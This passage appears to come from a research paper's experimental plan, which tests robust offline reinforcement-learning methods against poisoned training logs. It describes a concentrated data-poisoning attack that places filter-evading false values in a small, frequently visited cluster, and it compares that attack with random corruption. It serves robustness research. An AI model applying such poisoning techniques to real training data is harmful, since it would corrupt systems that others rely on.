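1. Build a small tabular problem, such as the tree of Zhang and colleagues, in which d, κ and the true best policy are known. Run R-LSVI and CR-PEVI on it along with the deep methods.
2. For the robots, group similar records into clusters. Choose a cluster that holds about 1% of the log but that a policy trained on clean data visits often.
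3. Spend the budget once on this cluster and once on random records. Use false values that are common elsewhere in the log, so that no filter can spot them.
4. Repeat both attacks at ε = 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%.
5. Fix all settings in advance in one set of runs, supply the true ε in a second, and tune on the clean simulator in a third.

If the scores of deep methods depend on genuine records keeping a local majority, the concentrated attack should cause a collapse at an ε of about 0.5%, a hundredth of the level for the random attack. The threshold may be higher because networks also learn from neighboring clusters. The tabular problem can also test the factor d. With 500 alterations in 100,000 records and equal coverage, a concentrated attack shifts one pair's mean reward by 0.125 if there are 25 pairs and by 0.5 if there are 100. The effect of a random attack does not depend on the number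 of pairs.

Experiments must vary ε over several powers of ten to show how the loss grows with ε. Suppose a method loses 40 points at ε = 10%. At 1% it would lose 4 points if the loss is linear in ε and 12.6 if it follows √ε. With a standard deviation of 7 points across seeds, about 12 seeds for each condition would make this difference three standard errors. At 0.1% the losses would be 0.4 and 4 points, and the same precision would take about 70 seeds, which is feasible for a tabular problem but difficult on a robot.

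R-LSVI also needs a control run on the clean log with the same assumed values of ε, because its bonus can lower return even there. This run would separate the loss caused by the bonus from the loss caused by false records. A loss that grows linearly with ε would be consistent with the √ε theorem, which gives only an upper bound. If the loss kept following √ε under the strongest attack, that would be evidence that a better proof alone could not improve the rate for that algorithm.
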